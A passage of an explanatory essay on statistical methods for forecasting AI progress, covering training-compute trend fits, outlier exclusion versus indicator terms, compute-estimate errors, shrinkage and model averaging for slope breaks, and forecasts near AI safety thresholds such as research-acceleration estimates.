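| Systems in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for May 2020, relative to GPT-3's compute |
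|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 3.3 months | about 37 times |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 3.6 months | about 7 times |

AlphaGo Zero's training compute was about 28 times the value on the trend line through the other 11 systems. It was also the newest system, so it had a lot of leverage on the fitted trend. An impulse indicator for it would have improved the forecast considerably, but the remaining trend would still have been too steep. Sevilla's group later refitted the trend for the same years with 31 systems and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, or 4.5 months without the seven systems that used the most compute for their time.

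Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, checked OpenAI's forecast after three years. The largest training runs had grown by less than one doubling since 2018, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before. Staying on the forecast trend would have taken roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. OpenAI had warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term.

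The AlphaGo systems probably exaggerated the slowdown too. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system, AlphaGo Zero doubled that within a year, and no model used more than AlphaGo Zero until August 2021. One commenter pointed out that these two systems made the trend look steeper in 2018, when they were at the end of the series, and made later growth look slower once they were near the start of the new period.

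### A group defined by its own compute

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022 and divided them into eras. They also split the most recent era into regular-scale and large-scale systems:

| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 0.77 |
| 2010–2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 months | 0.70 |
| 2016–2022 | All | 79 | 6.7 months | 0.33 |
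| 2016–2022 | Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 months | 0.48 |
| 2016–2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 months | 0.66 |

The break around 2010 is convincing because the pace nearly quadrupled, many systems came afterwards, and moving the start of the new era to 2012 changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

The large-scale group is more doubtful. It works as a group indicator L, which gives its members their own level and slope:

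log(compute) = a + bt + L(c + dt)

Sevilla and colleagues first picked the members by looking at the plot. They then chose a threshold of 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of systems from around the same time, which would select those members automatically. They disclosed this and said they were not confident in the distinction.

Membership in the group depends on compute, the quantity that the regression is supposed to explain. If there were only one trend, with normally distributed scatter around it, about 22% of systems would still lie above the threshold, and giving them their own level would remove about half of the scatter. In the real data, 19 of 79 systems, or 24%, are in the group. So neither the size of the group nor the higher R² is much evidence of a second trend. The better argument for a second trend is that large companies began to spend far more on a few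 projects, which researchers could check using budgets.

The group is also hard to use in forecasts, because assigning a future model to it requires knowing roughly how much compute the model will use. If a forecaster assumes that the largest models will follow the large-scale line, the forecast for March 2023 is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that GPT-4, which came out that month, used 2 × 10²⁵, about 14 times as much. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slower growth of the large-scale group might be noise.

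### Exclusions as hidden indicators

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used a simpler definition of the frontier: models among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. It found that growth had slowed around 2018, but the size of the slowdown depended on the AlphaGo systems:

| Result | Both included | Both excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth, with a slope change | 3.3 times a year | 4.2 times a year |
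| Recent growth, with a slope change and a jump | 4.4 times a year | 4.8 times a year |
| Reduction in BIC from adding a slope change | 37.9 | 20.9 |
| Held-out squared error, single slope | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Held-out squared error, with a slope change | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Over three years, growth of 4.2 times a year multiplies compute by 74, and growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies it by 36. Epoch AI reported both rates but preferred the higher one because the two systems "single-handedly warp the trend".

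Leaving the two systems out gives the same line as keeping them and adding an indicator for each, by the equivalence that Salkever used. The degrees of freedom are also the same, because deleting an observation reduces them by one, as does adding a coefficient.

BIC adds a penalty of ln n for an indicator, which appears in the equation, but none for an exclusion, which may appear only in a note on the data. The excluded systems are also left out of the held-out error, which probably explains much of its fall from 0.74 to 0.53. A reader should therefore count each excluded outlier as an extra term, and ask when the analyst chose it and whether something similar could happen again.

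Epoch AI gave a reason for excluding the two AlphaGo outliers that doesn't depend on their size. These systems played a game, and most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data. The same is true of AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which are also in Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, but Epoch AI's note names only the two outliers. A rule that excluded every game-playing system would be easier to defend. It still wouldn't justify a narrow prediction interval, because another company could decide to spend far more than its rivals on one project.

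Excluding a system from a series of record-setters can change which other systems count as records, whereas adding an indicator after the series is chosen does not. Sevilla and colleagues had seven record-setting systems for 2016–2022. When they excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the number rose to nine, because four systems smaller than AlphaGo Zero now counted as records. R² rose from 0.66 to 0.93, and the upper end of the 95% interval for growth fell from 1.6 to 0.6 powers of ten a year. If they had instead added an indicator for the two AlphaGo systems after choosing the record-setters, only five systems would have determined the line.

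For Google DeepMind's largest models, adding a break with a jump to the trend reduced BIC by 34 and gave a lower BIC than the single slope in every resampled dataset. But it also raised the held-out squared error from 1.37 to 1.50, so Epoch AI kept the single slope.

### Current growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate uses models that ranked among the five largest. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have meant growth by a factor of about 11.5 a year.

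Restricting the series to language models excludes the AlphaGo systems by a general rule instead of by name. Starting in 2020 is still a choice, but it matters less now that there are six years of data. Someone forecasting in mid-2020 faced a much wider range of growth rates. In earlier data, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations by December 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, released that month, is 5 × 10²⁵. A rate of 4 times a year gets much closer, but Epoch AI chose that rate using data that already included Gemini Ultra.

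### Catch-up efficiency

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and analysts call the rate of this reduction catch-up algorithmic progress. One online analysis estimated this rate using a benchmark index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of several score levels, the analysis kept the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

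The weighted average slope across the levels was 1.76 powers of ten a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about 58 each year. A critic suspected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and when an early model uses more compute, later reductions look larger.

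| Models in the analysis | Weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 (58 times a year) | 1.21 (16 times a year) |
| Without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 | 1.64 (44 times a year) | 1.21 (16 times a year) |

The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause of the high estimate, but still thought the estimate changed significantly for dropping only two data points. The critic preferred the median because it is less sensitive to outliers. The yearly factors for individual score levels ranged from 1.15 to more than 19,000, and including Grok 4 produced one above 10¹⁶, which is faster than any plausible improvement in training methods. A few levels with extreme slopes can pull up the mean. Choosing between the mean and the median changes the estimate far more than dropping the two models does.

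Missing data can have the same effect as an exclusion. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level, but the analysis had no good estimate of its compute. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, including it would have taken Grok 3 off the line and made the slope at that level less steep.

The critic also made a forecast that can be checked against later models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The critic predicted that a year later some model would score 65 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The central estimate is a 13-fold reduction, which the analyst also considered quite likely. Both therefore expected a reduction closer to the median than to the mean.

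### Errors in the compute estimates

Most compute figures for recent models are outsiders' guesses. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning.

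A forecaster replying to backslashN had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic's statement, the forecaster halved the assumed chip time and guessed that Anthropic had used a more precise number format, in which the same chips perform fewer operations. The forecaster also noted that, given the word "most", the larger Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

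If every estimate in a series is too high by the same factor, the trend line's slope stays the same, but if the error grows over time, the slope changes. Epoch AI's frontier trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. If the newest estimates were four times too high and the oldest were correct, the true increase would be about 2,500-fold, and growth would be about 3.9 times a year instead of 5. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic's statement doesn't cover other companies' models.

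The usual confidence intervals don't allow for errors that affect many models in the same direction, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently companies use their chips. Sevilla and colleagues multiplied each estimate by a separate random number between ½ and 2, so errors in different models tended to cancel out. Errors can also be much larger than twofold. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30. Half of the models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year, so the newest part of the compute trend is based on very few observations.

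## How should a forecast be discounted for event indicators?

An impulse indicator usually calls for a wider prediction interval around the same point forecast. After a step or slope change, the forecast should fall between the old trend and the new one, and closer to the new one when more observations support it. Forecasters who discount too much and ignore a real break keep missing in the same direction, as several AI forecasters did in 2026.

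### Restate the fit

The first step is to score the line without the help of its indicators. In the eight-point example, the regression with indicators at t = 4 and t = 6 has an R² of 0.99. Setting both indicators to zero leaves the line 0.69 + 1.03t, which misses those two scores by +4.18 and −2.89. The sum of squared residuals rises from 0.79 to

0.79 + 4.18² + 2.89² = 26.6

and R² falls to 1 − 26.6/58, or 0.54.

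This figure can never exceed the plain line's 0.56. With the indicators set to zero, the other regression is also a straight line, and no straight line has a smaller sum of squared residuals on these eight scores than the plain line, which was fitted by least squares.

The gap between 0.54 and 0.56 is small, so the line is reasonable and an analyst could keep it, but would have to drop the claimed precision. This approach works only for impulse indicators, because a step or slope change continues into the forecast.

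### Put the events back into the interval

The regression with indicators gives the forecast for t = 9 a standard deviation of 0.58, which assumes that nothing like the two events will happen again. Suppose instead that each period has a probability p of an event, and that m is the average squared size of an event. If events last one period and are as likely to be positive as negative, the forecast variance h periods ahead is

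V(h) + p × m

where V(h) is the variance from the regression with indicators. If each event shifts the level permanently, every period adds its own contribution:

V(h) + h × p × m

Here p is 2/8 and m is (4.18² + 2.89²)/2 = 12.9, so p × m is about 3.2. The forecast standard deviations are:

| Assumption | t = 9 | t = 12 | t = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more events | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Events last one period | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
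| Events shift the level permanently | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

In this series the scores went back to the line after both events, which favours the middle row.

Events that change the slope add even more uncertainty, because their effect grows every period. For these events, the sum of squares from 1 to h replaces h in the second formula. Eight periods ahead, that sum is 204, so uncertainty about future slope changes soon outweighs every other source of uncertainty.

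A standard deviation of 1.9 also doesn't describe the shape of the forecast distribution. Three times out of four there is no event, and the score should land close to the line. If event sizes follow a normal distribution, half of all outcomes fall within about 0.5 of the forecast, but a 95% interval has to reach ±4.7. The usual two standard deviations would give only ±3.8.

Two events are too few to estimate precisely how often events happen. An exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from 3% to 65%. Over that range, with m fixed at 12.9, the standard deviation for t = 9 runs from 0.9 to 3.0. The event sizes are even less certain. If they are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the two observed values are compatible with a typical size anywhere from 1.9 to about 23.

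The plain line is a sensible default for a series this short. It has a forecast standard deviation of 2.6 and an interval of ±6.4, and it needs no estimate of p or m. The event calculation is more useful when the analyst can estimate p from a longer record, such as one of how often earlier models from many laboratories missed their trends.

### Shrink the new slope toward the old one

With a slope change, the analyst has an old slope b₁ and a new slope b₂, estimated with variances v₁ and v₂. Let τ be the typical size of a real change in slope, judged from other evidence. The best compromise, assuming normal errors, is

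b₁ + w(b₂ − b₁), with w = (τ² + v₁)/(τ² + v₁ + v₂)

The new slope gets little weight if its own estimate is noisy (large v₂) or if real changes tend to be small (small τ).

For separate lines split between t = 5 and t = 6, the old slope is 1.4 and the new one 2.5. The variances are 0.38 and 1.89.

| Typical real change, τ | Weight on new slope, w | Slope | Forecast for t = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 1.58 | 14.9 |
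| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 15.4 |
| 1.4 (the slope often doubles or stops) | 0.55 | 2.01 | 17.0 |
| No shrinkage | 1 | 2.50 | 19.5 |

The first row reproduces the step model, which forces both segments to share a slope. Even an analyst who thinks doublings are common should move only about halfway to the new slope.

The hard part is choosing τ. By nostalgebraist's count, two laboratories have each roughly doubled their pace since 2024, so a doubling isn't unusual. A small τ would be right if AI progress had run at one pace for decades. Given these doublings, a τ calibrated on slower-moving fields would cause too much shrinkage.

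### Average the forecasts

Shrinkage blends two versions of one model. When the candidates differ more than that, the analyst can give each a probability and update it as data arrive:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the new data are under one model divided by how probable they are under the other.

Anthropic's scores from April 2026 supply three candidate slopes: about 15.5 AECI points a year before Claude Mythos Preview, and 28.8 or 67.4 afterwards, depending on the breakpoint. The expected gain over the next year depends heavily on the weights:

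| Weight on 15.5 | Weight on 28.8 | Weight on 67.4 | Average gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 18% | 2% | 18.9 |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 24.7 |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 28.7 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 37.2 |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from the slowest line to the middle one adds 1.3 points to the forecast, while moving them to the steepest line adds 5.2. The steepest line therefore has the most influence per unit of weight, although it is based on the least data, two models 61 days apart. Equal weights make the forecast depend heavily on that line, even though they look neutral.

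Suppose an analyst started with the weights in the second row, and by the end of October the frontier had gained 16 points, roughly what a rate of 29 a year implies. The three lines predicted gains of 9, 16 and 38 points. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 4 points, a 16-point gain is about 5 times as likely under the middle line as under the slowest, and the steepest is practically ruled out. The weights become 28%, 72% and 0%.

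The average forecast for the following year barely changes, from 24.7 to 25.0, but the standard deviation across the models' forecasts falls from 15 points to 6. Reporting only the average would hide what the analyst learned in those seven months. It is better to publish the weights and the separate forecasts, especially since none of the three lines predicts a gain of 25.

Petropoulos and colleagues report that the best entries in the M4 forecasting competition combined several methods, and that combining helps more when the methods' errors aren't strongly correlated. The three AECI lines share nearly all their data, so averaging them is a way to express uncertainty about the breakpoint but won't cancel many errors.

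Sometimes the data barely change the weights. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the estimate of that date stayed at the analyst's prior. The same analysis considers a forecaster who believes in accelerating growth and splits the weight evenly between the quadratic and the power law. Those two curves give average dates of November 2027 and January 2028 for a one-month time horizon, while the straight line gives September 2028. Giving the straight line half of the weight would move the combined date from December 2027 to spring 2028. How much weight to give it is a prior judgement that the forecaster should state.

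### The cost of ignoring a real break

The econometricians David Hendry, Jennifer Castle and Michael Clements have long argued that unmodelled shifts are a main cause of forecast failure. Such a shift makes forecasts miss repeatedly in the same direction, whereas random noise causes misses in both directions.

A noise-free series makes this easy to see. Let scores rise by 1 a period up to t = 8 and by 2 a period afterwards. One forecaster refits a plain line after every new score. Another uses the same slope but starts from the latest score, which forecasters call re-basing:

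forecast = latest score + slope × periods ahead

| Forecast for | Shortfall, refitted line | Shortfall, re-based line |
|---|---|---|
| t = 9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| t = 10 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| t = 11 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| t = 12 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| t = 13 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The refitted line gets worse for at least five periods, even though each refit includes every new score, because the eight old scores keep pulling it down. After a one-time permanent shift in level, re-basing would remove nearly all of the error at once, and the forecaster wouldn't need to identify, date or explain the break.

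Re-basing at each date makes forecasts less accurate when the outliers are temporary, because it carries each one-off surprise into the next forecast. In the original eight-point series, it raises the average miss over the last five scores from 3.1 to 3.5. A compromise is to start from the average of the last two or three residuals.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast that heavily discounted a possible recent speed-up. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about 5 hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. METR's four-month doubling time leads to about 50 hours. If that was the alternative, the median was only about a fifth of the way from the slow trend to the fast one on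 a logarithmic scale.

Within weeks of Cotra's forecast, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from that figure with the old seven-month doubling time gives 38 hours by year-end, close to Cotra's 80th percentile. But the estimate was a single measurement with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from METR's alternative estimate of 7 hours, the same calculation gives 22 hours, and Cotra's median still looks reasonable. Cotra didn't take the exact number literally either, but still concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

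Other forecasts were also too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published model-based forecasts. Even the most aggressive of these gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now take METR's findings to imply a speed-up of at least 1.7 times.

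### Forecasts near a safety threshold

When a forecast decides whether safeguards go into force, the two errors have different costs. A false alarm means precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, or a delayed release. A miss means safeguards that arrive after the danger. If these cost F and M, acting is worthwhile once the probability of crossing the threshold exceeds

F / (F + M)

If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the company should act at 20%.

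Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the earlier pace, and METR's main estimate of the slope ratio is 1.9. Reading METR's confidence interval as a roughly lognormal distribution around 1.9 gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. Shrinking the estimate a tenth of the way toward no change, on a logarithmic scale, lowers it to 1.8 and the chance to about 28%. Both point estimates fall below the threshold, and both probabilities are well above 20%. (The calculation ignores the policy's stricter baseline and its condition on the cause.)

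This problem arose with Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The 0.03 difference between METR's slope ratio and 2 is far smaller than any of the uncertainties above, so "below 2" was not a safe basis for a yes-or-no answer.

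The company should account for the harm of a miss when it sets the probability at which it acts, rather than by inflating the forecast. Others can then see that threshold and argue about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the related point that a plan is bad if it needs AI progress to be slow in 2027, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

### Cotra's extrapolation of November 2026

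Cotra used METR's finding of a doubled pace to argue that superintelligence could be less than a year away. The argument has four steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so to double the overall pace, methods must have improved 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in work has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
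3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes ever more help from AI. Cotra guesses that the speed-up in work is now about 10 times.
4. Better AI speeds up researchers further, which produces better AI sooner.

The first three steps all start from the change of slope, and the squaring magnifies any error in it. If better methods normally supply a share f of capability growth, a slope ratio of r requires methods to improve 1 + (r − 1)/f times as fast. Cotra's initial figure of 2.5 to 3 corresponds to a share between two-thirds and one-half. METR's other estimates of the ratio then give:

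| Slope ratio | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 3.9–4.8 | 15–23 |

If the events are set to zero, as in the restated fit, the ratio is 1 and no speed-up is required. Support for a large speed-up would then have to come from other evidence, mainly the October staff polls, where the figure was about 12 times. Cotra notes that this agrees well with the estimate of 10.

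In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes both the polls and the attribution to AI. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers even 7 times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times, but expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

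Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in compute for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for everything else. By Cotra's method, a speed-up in work of only about 3 to 4 times would be enough to produce that. There is no public information on whether experimental compute grew that fast.

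The fourth step needs more than a change of slope, because a slope ratio compares two average rates and can't show whether the newer rate is itself rising. nostalgebraist describes the pace as roughly constant before and after each laboratory's break. The case for compounding therefore rests on the mechanism, not on the AECI trend line. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the mechanism some support, reporting that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. dprkay expects spending to become one limit. At OpenAI, AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks to $7,500 a day, and dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable.

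Here is how much each assumption matters for the AECI, with a yearly doubling of the pace standing in for compounding (an illustrative rate, not Cotra's):

| Assumption | Weight | Gain in one year | Gain in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | 20% | 15 | 30 |
| Constant new pace | 50% | 29 | 58 |
| Pace doubles every year | 30% | 42 | 126 |
| Weighted average | | 30 | 73 |

One year ahead, the average is almost the same as continuing the new line. Two years ahead, compounding contributes more than half of the average despite its 30% weight. The right discount therefore depends on how far ahead the forecast goes, and a claim about superintelligence relies on the part of the curve where compounding matters most.

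In the subtitle, Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on acceleration compounding. Cotra also writes that "substantially more or less is plausible" than a tenfold speed-up, and discloses not having seen the unredacted report. But Cotra calls growing speed-ups from automation a reasonable default expectation, and a sceptic would give that expectation less weight.

Lifland and colleagues show how such a forecast changes with the method. They estimate when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. Extending the recent pace with no further acceleration gives July or September 2027. Extending staff's self-reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. When they also require a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May,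 the median moves later.

So a date in 2027 requires the new slope to last, though it doesn't require compounding. The methods also agree more than independent methods would, because they draw on much of the same recent evidence from Anthropic. Restricting a model to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up is the opposite of shrinkage. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, and METR's estimate is uncertain, so a full update would give a value below 1.7 unless the forecasters had decided that the old model was wrong. They looked for reasons why it was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.
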